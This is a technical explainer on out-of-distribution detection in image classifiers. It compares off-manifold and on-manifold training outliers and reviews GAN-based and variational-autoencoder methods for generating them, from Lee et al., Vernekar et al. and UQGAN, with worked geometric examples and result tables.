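# Off-manifold and on-manifold outliers: which out-of-distribution samples a classifier needs to learn where its training data end

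## The in-distribution boundary and the two kinds of outlier

An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Engineers fit it to labelled examples and usually test it on other examples from the same source. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-set assumption and point out that it fails in use, because a deployed system meets inputs of kinds absent from the training set. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising such inputs while still classifying the familiar ones correctly. Here, in-distribution data are inputs from the classifier's training distribution, and an outlier (or out-of-distribution sample) is an input from a region where that distribution has negligible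 density.

An ordinary classifier cannot decline an input. Its last layer computes one score per class, z₁ to zₙ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These always add up to one, with no share left for "none of these", so a network trained only on cats and dogs will call a photograph of a lorry a cat or a dog. Discarding inputs whose top probability is low helps only if that probability falls as inputs move away from the training data. But *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from the ReLU function max(0, x), a very common design, almost always give high confidence far from the data.

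Standard training doesn't correct this. The training loss is a sum over training examples, so it constrains the network's output at those examples and, indirectly, around them, but leaves it unconstrained elsewhere. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the result in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) with a four-class problem in the plane, where the four class regions extend indefinitely beyond the data. When they add a fifth class made of outliers close around the data, the four regions shrink and become bounded.

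The reason to train on outliers is that they supply examples in regions where the loss would otherwise not constrain the classifier. Vernekar and colleagues note that a finite sample cannot represent an unbounded space, so covering every such region is impossible. A common strategy is therefore to place outliers just outside the data, in the hope that the network will also reject inputs farther away.

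"Just outside the data" means just outside the in-distribution boundary, the edge of the region that the in-distribution data occupy. This boundary is easy to confuse with the class decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one known class to another. Suppose the cats fill one disc in the plane and the dogs fill another disc beside it. A good class decision boundary is the straight line midway between them. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) generalises this line to a "decision axis", the set of points that are equally close to two or more classes and closer to no other. The in-distribution boundary consists of the two circles around the discs. The midway line touches neither circle, and you can't work out from its position where the cats stop. A point a thousand units beyond the cats, on the side away from the dogs, is still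 on the cat side of the line. If the data thin out gradually, as with a bell curve, someone has to choose a density below which a point counts as outside, so the in-distribution boundary is partly a convention.

### Manifolds, tangents and normals

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. Images of a handwritten 3 vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the size of the loops. The manifold hypothesis generalises this observation to say that high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved and with any number of dimensions, that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. Researchers still dispute the hypothesis, although many credit it with part of the success of deep learning (Schulte and Rügamer,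 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*).

Classification usually calls for a multi-class form of the manifold hypothesis, in which each class has its own manifold and low-density regions separate the manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer cite Brown and colleagues (2023) as evidence for this. Brown and colleagues found that images of one class seem to share a connected region while different classes occupy disconnected regions, and that the estimated dimension differs between classes.

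At any point on a manifold, the tangent directions run along it and the normal directions run perpendicular to it. Slanting the 3 slightly more is roughly a tangent move, while brightening one corner pixel is roughly a normal one. The codimension is the number of independent normal directions, which equals the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold.

For images, the codimension is very large. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) estimates the dimension of image classes from the distances between neighbouring images and the angles between the directions to those neighbours. The variants of the method that correct for differences in contrast give 32 to 34 dimensions for the bird and cat classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values,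 which leaves over 3,000 normal directions. The estimates for two classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, were between 39 and 59. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had earlier estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet as a whole, with 150,528 pixel values per image.

None of these estimates deserves much trust. Without the contrast correction, Huang and colleagues get 16 to 21 for the same two CIFAR-10 classes. They also report that methods based on diffusion models have given 66 to 152 for individual handwritten digits, while their own method gives about 14 and 20 for the two digits they tried. Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension rises. But the disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because even at 152 dimensions,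 a digit image would have 632 normal directions out of 784.

### A square patch in three dimensions

A three-dimensional example shows why the directions matter. Suppose the in-distribution data fill the square of points (x, y, z) with x and y between −1 and 1 and z = 0. The manifold is the horizontal plane z = 0, and the data occupy only part of it. The tangent directions are horizontal, the normal direction is vertical, and the codimension is 1.

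An off-manifold outlier is close to the data but outside the manifold. For example, the point (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) is a tenth of a unit above the patch. An on-manifold outlier is on the manifold, just beyond the region that the data occupy. The point (1.1, 0.2, 0) is one, since it lies in the plane a tenth of a unit past the edge of the patch. Vernekar and colleagues named these Type I and Type II, and generated both.

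Suppose the training set contains the data and dense layers of off-manifold outliers a tenth of a unit above and below every part of the patch. A rule that accepts every point on or near the plane (say, with z between −0.05 and 0.05) classifies every training point correctly, but it also accepts (1000, 0, 0), which is far from the patch. Adding any number of outliers above and below the patch would not expose this error.

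Suppose the training set contains the data and a dense frame of on-manifold outliers, which lie in the plane a tenth of a unit past the patch's edge on all four sides. The rule "accept whatever projects into the patch" (x and y both between −1.05 and 1.05, at any height) again makes no training error. But it accepts every point in an endless column above and below the patch, including (0, 0, 1000). Combining the two conditions gives the desired boundary, a thin closed box around the data.

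Statisticians have long had names for these positions. In *robust statistics*, which studies estimates that a few odd points cannot spoil, they fit a plane to the data and measure how far each point lies from the plane and how far its projection onto the plane lies from the bulk of the projections. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes a three-dimensional case much like the patch. Points off the plane whose projections fall within the bulk are "orthogonal outliers", points on the plane but far from the bulk are "good leverage points", and points that are off the plane and whose projections are far from the bulk are "bad leverage points". *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) adds that orthogonal outliers cannot be distinguished from regular data after projection onto the plane, which is the same mistake the column rule makes. Good leverage points are "good"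 because they help someone estimate the plane, but someone who wants to know where the data end has to reject them.

The patch also shows why coverage matters. Coverage is the share of the in-distribution boundary that has a training outlier nearby. If the frame of on-manifold outliers has only its right-hand side, a classifier can fit the training data with the rule "accept whatever has x below 1.05", which accepts points arbitrarily far to the left. But high coverage can be misleading. If the patch is 0.02 thick, its top and bottom have a combined area of 8, and its rim has an area of 0.16. Off-manifold outliers could then cover the top and bottom, which make up 98% of the boundary, and the classifier could still accept the whole plane because the rim is uncovered.

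### What the patch proves

The example proves that neither kind of outlier alone is enough to guarantee a closed boundary. For each kind, it gives a rule that fits every training point but still accepts some out-of-distribution points as in-distribution.

Even both kinds of outlier together do not force a closed boundary. The layers above and below the patch and the frame around it leave a diagonal gap, towards points that are both off the plane and past the edge, and a contrived rule could extend the in-distribution region through it. Some contrived rule can do the same with any finite set of outliers. With only one kind of outlier, however, the rule that leaves the region open is simpler than the correct one, because the plane rule and the column rule each drop a condition that the box needs. A network could therefore plausibly learn such a rule in practice, though its inductive biases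 might also close the region without the missing outliers.

There is some evidence that a network trained with only on-manifold outliers tends to learn the endless column. All the data and outliers then have z = 0. The gradient for a first-layer neuron's weight on z is a sum of terms, each multiplied by the z of some training point, so it is zero and the weight keeps its random starting value throughout training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) build on this fact in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They trained small networks to separate two classes, using 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space. With the usual starting weights, a rather small vertical move from a data point crossed the boundary between the classes. When they shrank the starting weights, or added L2 regularization (a penalty that shrinks all weights a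 little at every step), the boundary was almost perpendicular to the plane. If one of the two classes consists of on-manifold outliers, a perpendicular boundary is the wall of the column. Their proofs cover only two-layer networks and flat manifolds, but their experiments with deeper networks gave similar results.

The argument is less rigorous with off-manifold outliers alone. The data and the outliers above and below them cover the same range of x and y, so nothing in the training set links a large x with rejection. How the network extrapolates determines where, if anywhere, the accepted region ends along x and y.

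A network's design can sometimes ensure that its accepted region is closed in every direction, both off the manifold and along it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a specially constructed extra class to a classifier and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones as an input moves far from the data. The proof doesn't establish how tightly the boundary fits around the data, because it only covers points far away.

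### Thick data, and data that fill their space

Real data have some thickness around their manifold. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 linear directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, with the last 5% spread over the other 2,856. That remainder presumably comes partly from noise and partly from curvature, which a flat subspace cannot follow. A classifier should therefore accept a tube around the manifold, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that a tube has the full dimension of the surrounding space however thin it is. An off-manifold outlier has to lie outside this tube. If its distance from the manifold is smaller than the noise, it is an ordinary in-distribution input mislabelled as an outlier. Huang and colleagues also note that noise at short range inflates estimates of the manifold's dimension towards that of the whole space, so the number of normal directions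 depends on the scale of measurement.

Noise in the normal directions gives the weights on those directions a training signal, but it is a poor substitute for off-manifold outliers. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows that the signal is weak. In linear regression, the number of examples has to grow with the inverse square of the noise level to keep the learned normal weight from blowing up, so halving the noise quadruples the number of examples needed. ReLU networks needed much more data than that in the paper's experiments. When the signal is strong enough, it favours a function that stays constant along the normals, because in the paper's setting the correct output does not depend on the noise. For a classifier trained on on-manifold outliers with the same noise as the data, staying constant along the normals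 means that the region it labels in-distribution is again a column extending off the manifold.

The other complication is that some data have no normal directions. A cloud of points that fills a region of the plane has codimension 0 in the plane, so all its outliers are on-manifold. The same is true of the patch if we discard the z coordinate. Whether an input is off-manifold therefore depends on the space used to describe it, and the answer can differ between pixel space and a network's feature space, the space of its internal activations. Conversely, data spread over a whole sphere have no edge along the surface, so they have no on-manifold outliers.

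### Training targets and measures

Training outliers are commonly used in one of two ways. A confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that pushes the classifier towards equal class probabilities on outliers (10% each, if there are ten classes), so that low confidence indicates an unfamiliar input. A reject class is an extra output class for all the training outliers, and its predicted probability serves as the outlier score. Vernekar and colleagues favour the reject class.

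Papers on outlier detection often report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

FPR95 and AUROC both depend heavily on the choice of test outliers. Near outliers resemble the training data, as an unseen breed of dog resembles the known breeds, and far outliers, such as an image of a texture, do not. Vernekar and colleagues trained one classifier on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and outliers they generated. Its FPR95 was 0.0% on images of random noise but 23.0% on the digits 5 to 9, although its AUROC on those digits, 93.8%, looks respectable.

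Near and far describe how closely an outlier resembles the training data, and this distinction does not correspond to the one between on-manifold and off-manifold outliers. A training digit with faint speckle added to its background is a very near outlier and pure static is a very far one, but both are off the manifold. Whether a handwritten 7 is on the manifold depends on how the manifold is defined. If each digit has its own manifold, the 7 lies off the manifolds of the training digits, 0 to 4. If all handwritten digits share a single manifold, the 7 lies on it, in a region that the training data do not cover.

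## Boundary samples from a GAN, and the gaps they leave

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples*, Lee et al. (2018) argued that a classifier learns more from outliers near its training data than from the same number spread over the whole input space. They expected that the effect of training at the in-distribution boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". They built a generator to supply the outliers.

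Lee and colleagues illustrated the claim with two Gaussian classes of points in the plane, inside a square running from −50 to 50 on both axes. A small network trained with 100 outliers from the whole square was still overconfident in areas near the data. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network had low confidence everywhere in the large square except around the two classes.

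The smaller square has 16% of the area of the large one, so 100 outliers are about six times as dense in it. Lee and colleagues expect that enough extra outliers from the large square would produce the same result, so the experiment shows that sampling from the smaller square is more efficient. It doesn't show that a thin layer of outliers at the edge of the data is enough, because the outliers were spread throughout the smaller square.

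### The confidence loss and the generator

Lee and colleagues train the classifier with the confidence loss,

E_in[−log P(y | x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P(· | x))].

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled training data, which falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The second term is an average over outliers, weighted by the constant β. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the n classes probability 1/n. The divergence is −log n − (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all the classes have equal probability, and it grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a divergence of about 1.85.

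The outliers come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks normally used to imitate a data set. The generator G turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator D returns the probability that an image is real. Training makes D better at telling real images from generated ones, while adjusting G so that D assigns higher probabilities to G's images.

Lee and colleagues train the classifier, the generator and the discriminator on a single objective:

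min_G max_D min_θ  E_in[−log P_θ(y | x)] + β · E_G[KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and E_G for an average over generated images. The cross-entropy term trains only the classifier. The two terms with D are the standard GAN loss, which pulls the generated images towards the training data. The KL term lowers the classifier's confidence on generated images and moves the generator towards images on which that confidence is already low. Lee and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign that training data are sparse. The KL term should therefore push the generated images away from the training data while the GAN loss keeps them close, so that they settle at the edge of those data.

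Training alternates between updating the discriminator, the generator and the classifier. The paper states that this is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective. That argument fails as it stands, because every discriminator step raises the objective.

Neither part of the generator's loss directly rewards coverage. The KL term scores each generated image separately, so a generator that puts all its images at one spot on the edge of the data can score as well as one whose images surround the data. The GAN loss favours variety when the generator is trained to imitate the data, because it reaches its minimum only when the generated images have the same distribution as the data. But if the generated images lie wholly outside the data, an ideal discriminator separates the two perfectly, and the GAN loss is the same whether the images surround the data or sit in one corner,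 near or far. A real discriminator is imperfect, so the loss still pulls the images towards the data to some extent.

### Results on images

For the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained 13-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They tested each classifier on the other dataset and on two more, TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) and LSUN (scenes such as rooms and buildings). The detector flags an input when the classifier's top class probability is low. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent, calculated from the detection rates in the paper. The "real outliers" are CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN classifier and SVHN images for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

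| Training data | Test outliers | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss, real outliers | Confidence loss, GAN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 0.1 (same source as training outliers) | 9.9 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.3 | 0.2 (same source as training outliers) | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
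| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0 | 89.5 | 60.9 |

In the more informative CIFAR-10 rows, training on house numbers as outliers taught the classifier to detect only house numbers, and its detection error on the two unseen collections rose slightly. Training on the GAN's outliers lowered the error on all three collections. Lee and colleagues think the house numbers failed because they did not cover the other test outliers. With the GAN, classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.1% to 81.4%.

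These gains probably overstate what the method would achieve in practice. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each set of test outliers to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate, so the method needed examples of those outliers even though the classifier never trained on them. In their own experiments, Hein and colleagues neither tuned nor trained on test outliers. The baseline was also very weak. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 39.6% on TinyImageNet and 40.7% on LSUN, both worse than chance, and the GAN raised these to 72.0% and 75.1%.

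Lee and colleagues tried to make the generated images more varied by adding a term that penalises images that lie in similar directions from the origin of pixel space. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the term cut the FPR95 from 60.9% to 50.9% on LSUN and from 65.0% to 55.2% on TinyImageNet, but raised it from 74.6% to 86.8% on SVHN. They left the term optional because the gains were small and inconsistent.

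The objective doesn't distinguish between off-manifold and on-manifold outliers, since both can be close to the data and have low confidence. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the boundary GAN's images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, though some resembled new digits. The boundary GAN therefore probably generates both kinds of outlier.

Whatever the mixture, the generated images can't surround the data in pixel space. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers, as in the paper's two-dimensional example, produces images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, while the boundary of a thin tube around the CIFAR-10 manifold has 3,071. The generator changes during training, so the classifier is trained on samples from many such surfaces, but these surfaces still have to lie where the classifier needs outliers.

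### Why confidence can return far from the data

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) questioned whether a classifier with low confidence at the boundary of its training data also has low confidence farther away. Their argument uses Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks.

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and move it straight outward to αx, with α growing. Because the number of regions is finite, the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class i is α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ and aᵢ are fixed for that region. The gap between the scores of classes i and j is

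α(vᵢ − vⱼ) · x + (aᵢ − aⱼ),

and it grows in proportion to α unless (vᵢ − vⱼ) · x happens to be exactly zero. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical vectors v in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, hardly ever false for a normally trained network. Under it, the result holds for almost every direction.

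The confidence loss makes the class scores nearly equal at the training outliers, but the scores can still change at different rates farther out. Suppose two classes have equal scores at the edge of the data, and the gap between them then grows by 0.01 per unit of distance. Ten units out, the leading class has a probability of 52%, so the loss appears to have worked. A thousand units out, the probability is more than 99.9%. Keeping confidence low at every distance would require all the class scores to change at the same rate in every outermost region. Hein and colleagues say it is "completely open" how to train a network to avoid the condition of their theorem.

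The theorem still applies to a network with a reject class, so the network still becomes almost certain of some class far from the data, but this is harmless if that class is the reject class. There is some reason to expect the reject class there when the outliers surround the data, because its score then has to overtake the others in every direction out from the data. If it is still gaining on them at the last outlier, it stays ahead as long as the scores continue in a straight line. But their slopes can change again past the last outlier, and the score of an ordinary class can then catch up. Vernekar and colleagues concede that they have no guarantee that the reject class scores highest far from the data.

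Hein and colleagues write that a reject option won't help with these inputs. They appear to mean a rule that abstains when confidence is low, and such a rule never rejects an input classified with 99.9% confidence. A reject class trained on outliers is different because it has its own score, and the classifier rejects an input when that score is the highest.

The theorem also has limited force for images because it needs an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues point this out, but add that the same idea can produce high-confidence images within the permitted range. For image classifiers, the theorem is a warning about how these networks extrapolate, and how much confidence returns within the permitted range is an empirical question.

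### Two Gaussians in a large square

Vernekar and colleagues tested the argument on a problem much like Lee and colleagues'. The in-distribution data are two Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Anything more than three standard deviations from both centres counts as an outlier, and the test area is again the square from −50 to 50. They compared outliers close to this boundary with outliers from the whole square, and they also compared the confidence loss with a reject class.

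When trained on boundary outliers with the confidence loss, the classifier was still highly confident in parts of the square far from both classes. It rejected those parts too when trained on the same outliers with a reject class. Outliers from the whole square are an easier case because they cover the test area with training examples, so the network has to extrapolate little.

This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' result, in which the confidence loss gave low confidence all over the large square. The results probably differ because the outliers were placed differently. Lee and colleagues spread theirs through the square from −20 to 20, which constrains how the scores change with distance over a broad band. A thin layer of outliers fixes the scores in one place but barely constrains their slopes. So the experiment undermines the stronger version of the original claim, that outliers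 at the boundary are enough, more than it undermines the advice to sample near the data.

The data in both experiments fill the plane, so every outlier is on-manifold, and a ring of points around each class covers the whole boundary. The reject class's success is therefore evidence only that it can close the accepted region along the manifold. If the same points lay in a plane inside three-dimensional space, a reject class would not close the endless column of the square-patch example.

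Lee and colleagues had also compared the two training targets, and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers using SVHN images as outliers, one with a reject class and the other with the confidence loss. Both detected SVHN images almost perfectly, but did worse than chance on TinyImageNet and LSUN. The reject class had AUROCs of 5.2% on TinyImageNet and 5.6% on LSUN, against 31.8% and 34.8% for the confidence loss. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reject class can overfit to the outliers used in training.

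The outliers in this comparison were real photographs of house numbers, so the poor result can't be due to generated samples, which Vernekar and colleagues blame. The photographs' limited coverage is a better explanation. In the two-Gaussian test, the outliers surround the data, so the reject class borders the in-distribution region on every side. House numbers resemble one another far more than they resemble other images outside CIFAR-10, so a reject class trained on them can end up detecting only house numbers. The confidence loss also did badly in the house-number comparison, so the two experiments together suggest that a reject class depends more on coverage than the confidence loss does, but extrapolates better when coverage is good.

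The first author's later thesis, *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection via Explicit Boundary Sample Generation* (Vernekar, 2020), gives some support for the reject class on images. It reports that classifiers with a reject class did better than confidence-loss classifiers and other detectors in most experiments on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. But the thesis also introduces a new way of generating the outliers, so the advantage may come from better outliers as much as from the reject class.

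### What pre-training had supplied

In a figure in Lee and colleagues' paper, an ordinary GAN generates points in the dense middle of two Gaussian classes, while their GAN generates points around the edges. This makes it look as though their generator finds the in-distribution boundary by itself.

In the appendix, Lee and colleagues report that before training the generator, they trained the classifier with the confidence loss on outliers sampled directly from a square around the data, from −10 to 10 on each axis. The classifier therefore already had low confidence on all sides of the data, and the generator only had to find the nearest part of that low-confidence region. This is circular, because the generator is meant to supply outliers, and here it relied on a classifier already trained on good ones. In two dimensions, anyone can get such outliers by picking random points and discarding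 those that fall among the data. In pixel space, random points look like static, and Lee and colleagues pre-trained the classifier on noise for the corresponding MNIST figure.

Without pre-training, the classifier is least confident along the decision boundary between classes, which is a poor indicator of where the data end. The KL term then pushes the generator to produce samples between the two classes but not on their far sides. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the GAN without pre-training, its samples covered only part of the in-distribution boundary.

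In their follow-up paper, Vernekar and colleagues came to the same view after "much hyper-parameter tuning". The generated samples were close to the data but did not cover the whole boundary. The researchers suspect that the loss is responsible, since it rewards low-confidence samples without requiring them to surround the data. The next section describes how the GAN failed on data from a sphere. Salehi and colleagues nevertheless repeated the original description two years later, presenting the generated samples as lying on the boundary between the in-distribution data and the outliers.

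### GANs that look for outliers elsewhere

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's part of the objective. Their generator is trained to produce images that are unlike the training data but on which the classifier is confident, and the classifier is trained to be less confident on them. This suits the problem of distant inputs better, because the generator produces samples in the regions where the classifier has become confident again. A boundary generator is trained to avoid those regions, since the KL term favors samples on which the classifier has low confidence.

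The change also means that the generator and the discriminator no longer compete, because both objectives now improve when the discriminator classifies generated images as unreal. Training therefore no longer keeps the generated images close to the data. But this gives the generator a larger space to search, and the objective doesn't ensure that it finds all the regions where the classifier is confident.

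On handwritten characters, Sricharan and Srivastava's version of the boundary GAN produced images that looked like complete characters, while the reversed GAN produced well-formed fragments. The complete characters are worrying because, if they are ordinary examples of the training classes, the confidence loss lowers the classifier's confidence on in-distribution inputs. The fragments are plausible off-manifold outliers, at least if the manifold consists of whole characters.

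With clothing pictures as test outliers, the reversed GAN clearly beat the boundary GAN and came close to a classifier trained on clothing pictures. On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN, the reversed GAN's AUROC was on average about 12% higher than the boundary GAN's. The paper is very short and has no ablations, so it doesn't show whether the new outliers are better because they are farther away or because the generator targets confident mistakes.

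Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022), in *UQGAN*, also tried to surround the data, but one class at a time. Their classifier has one output per class, which estimates the probability that an input is not in that class. The generator receives a class label along with its random numbers and makes "out-of-class" examples, which train only that class's output. A point generated just outside the cat class may therefore fall among the dog images without corrupting the dog output.

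UQGAN also has a term that spreads the generated points around each class. For each training example, the term penalises small angles between the directions from that example to the generated points of the same class. In a two-dimensional test with two overlapping Gaussian classes, the generated points surrounded each class without any pre-training of the generator. In this case at least, the earlier objective caused the gap in coverage, and a better objective could fix it.

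For images, Oberdiek and colleagues moved the generator to the latent space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. They first trained the autoencoder on in-distribution images and froze it. The generator produced codes of 32 numbers for MNIST and 128 for larger images, and the decoder turned these codes into images for the classifier.

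Every outlier therefore lies on the surface of images that the decoder can produce, which has at most 32 or 128 dimensions. This surface is a learned approximation of the data manifold, so the outliers are on-manifold to the extent that the approximation is good. An unusual code may decode to a picture unlike any real image, which would be off the true manifold. The method generates no outliers along the thousands of directions in pixel space that are perpendicular to the surface. Oberdiek and colleagues chose this partly to avoid generating adversarial noise, and they list the lack of protection against adversarial attacks as a limitation. Their paper swaps the Waterloo labels, using Type I for outliers on the manifold and Type II for those off it.

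The angle term seems to lose its effect as the latent space grows. Results on MNIST were comparatively bad without it, but its benefit was unclear on CIFAR-10, where the latent space had 128 dimensions. Oberdiek and colleagues suspect the curse of dimensionality. That is plausible, because random directions in 128 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular to one another, so the term can spread them little further.

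Their experiments also serve as an independent test of the boundary GAN. They trained on half the classes of each data set and tested on the other half together with several unrelated image collections. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. GEN, a 2020 method by Sensoy and colleagues, also trains a GAN in an autoencoder's latent space, but without class labels.

| Training classes from | Ordinary softmax | Boundary GAN | Separate class outputs, no generated outliers | UQGAN | GEN |
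|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 61.5 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 79.3 | 84.7 |

The boundary GAN made almost no difference to an ordinary classifier, except on digits. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Oberdiek and colleagues ran the GAN with the settings Lee and colleagues recommend, but studied the settings of their own method on the same outlier collections they used in the final tests. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the large gains Lee and colleagues reported after tuning on samples of the test outliers.

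UQGAN's generated outliers help, since the same kind of classifier does no better than softmax without them. Surrounding each class separately may not be the main reason, because GEN doesn't do this, yet it matches UQGAN on CIFAR-10 and beats it on TinyImageNet. Both methods generate their outliers in a latent space. GEN trains its classifier with a different loss, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it suggests that a generator produces useful outliers more easily when it outputs 128 numbers instead of every pixel.

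The exception is the nearest test on digits, where the classifier was trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9. The boundary GAN reached an AUROC of 95.3% and UQGAN 92.3%. Oberdiek and colleagues describe their method as stronger here, which is true only of a variant that averages the predictions of 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. That variant scored 95.5%, and its lead over the boundary GAN is smaller than the variation between training runs.

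## Generating both kinds of outlier with a variational autoencoder

The boundary GAN has to search for the edge of the data, but nothing in its objective makes it search on every side. In the follow-up to their critique of the confidence loss, Vernekar and colleagues instead compute outliers from a fitted model of the data manifold. They move off the manifold from each training image to get off-manifold outliers, and along it to the edge of each class to get on-manifold outliers. They put both kinds in one reject class rather than use the confidence loss, because they expect the reject class to extrapolate better.

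The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder maps each image to a single code, while a variational one maps it to a distribution over codes, described by a mean and a spread. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from a code drawn from this distribution and penalizes distributions that are far from a standard Gaussian. This penalty keeps the codes packed together, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar images. The model is conditional because it also receives the class label, which gives the decoder a separate surface of images for each class, in line with the multi-class manifold hypothesis.

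Vernekar and colleagues used codes of 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST. For a given digit label, the decoder's outputs therefore form a surface of at most 8 dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of images. The method treats this surface as the data manifold, but it probably has too few dimensions, since even Huang and colleagues' low estimates for single digits were about 14 and 20.

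### Stepping off the surface

Call the encoder h and the decoder g. To make an off-manifold outlier from a training image x, the method encodes it as z = h(x), using the mean of the cloud, and computes the decoder's Jacobian there:

J(x) = ∂g(z)/∂z, at z = h(x)

For a digit, J is a table with 784 rows and 8 columns. Each column gives how fast every pixel changes as one number in the code increases. The columns are therefore tangent directions, and together they span all the tangent directions at that point.

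A vector v is normal to the surface if it is perpendicular to every column of J, which means that Jᵀv = 0. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the null space of Jᵀ. If the 8 columns are independent, the null space has 784 − 8 = 776 dimensions. The method draws a random vector v of length 1 from it and produces the outlier

x̃ = x + βv,

where β is a random number between 0.1 and 1.

The calculation is easy to do by hand for the decoder g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²/2), whose surface is a sheet bent into a trough. A training point with the code (0.75, 0.5) is at x = (0.75, 0.5, 0.28). Increasing z₁ moves the point in the direction (1, 0, 0.75), because the slope of z₁²/2 is z₁, and increasing z₂ moves it in the direction (0, 1, 0). These two directions are the columns of J.

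A normal vector then has to satisfy v₁ + 0.75v₃ = 0 and v₂ = 0. Only two vectors of length 1 do so, (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and its opposite. With β = 0.5, the former gives the outlier

(0.75, 0.5, 0.28) + 0.5 × (−0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.45, 0.5, 0.68),

which is half a unit from the sheet. A bigger step doesn't always take the outlier farther from the manifold. Beyond β = 1.25, this one would be closer to the opposite wall of the trough than to its starting point.

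### Moving along the surface to the edge

For on-manifold outliers, the method looks at where the training images' codes lie. If you pick a training image at random and encode it, the distribution of the resulting code is the aggregate posterior,

q(z) = ∫ q(z | x) p_in(x) dx,

where p_in is the distribution of the training data and q(z | x) is the encoder's cloud for x. Vernekar and colleagues assume that the decoder is smooth, so that regions with few codes correspond to regions with few images. The edge of the codes then marks the edge of the data along the manifold.

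They approximate q(z) with one Gaussian per class, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Distance from the mean is the Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between the coordinates. They find the distance r that encloses 95% of the training data, draw codes uniformly from the surface of the ellipsoid

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = r²,

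and decode them into images.

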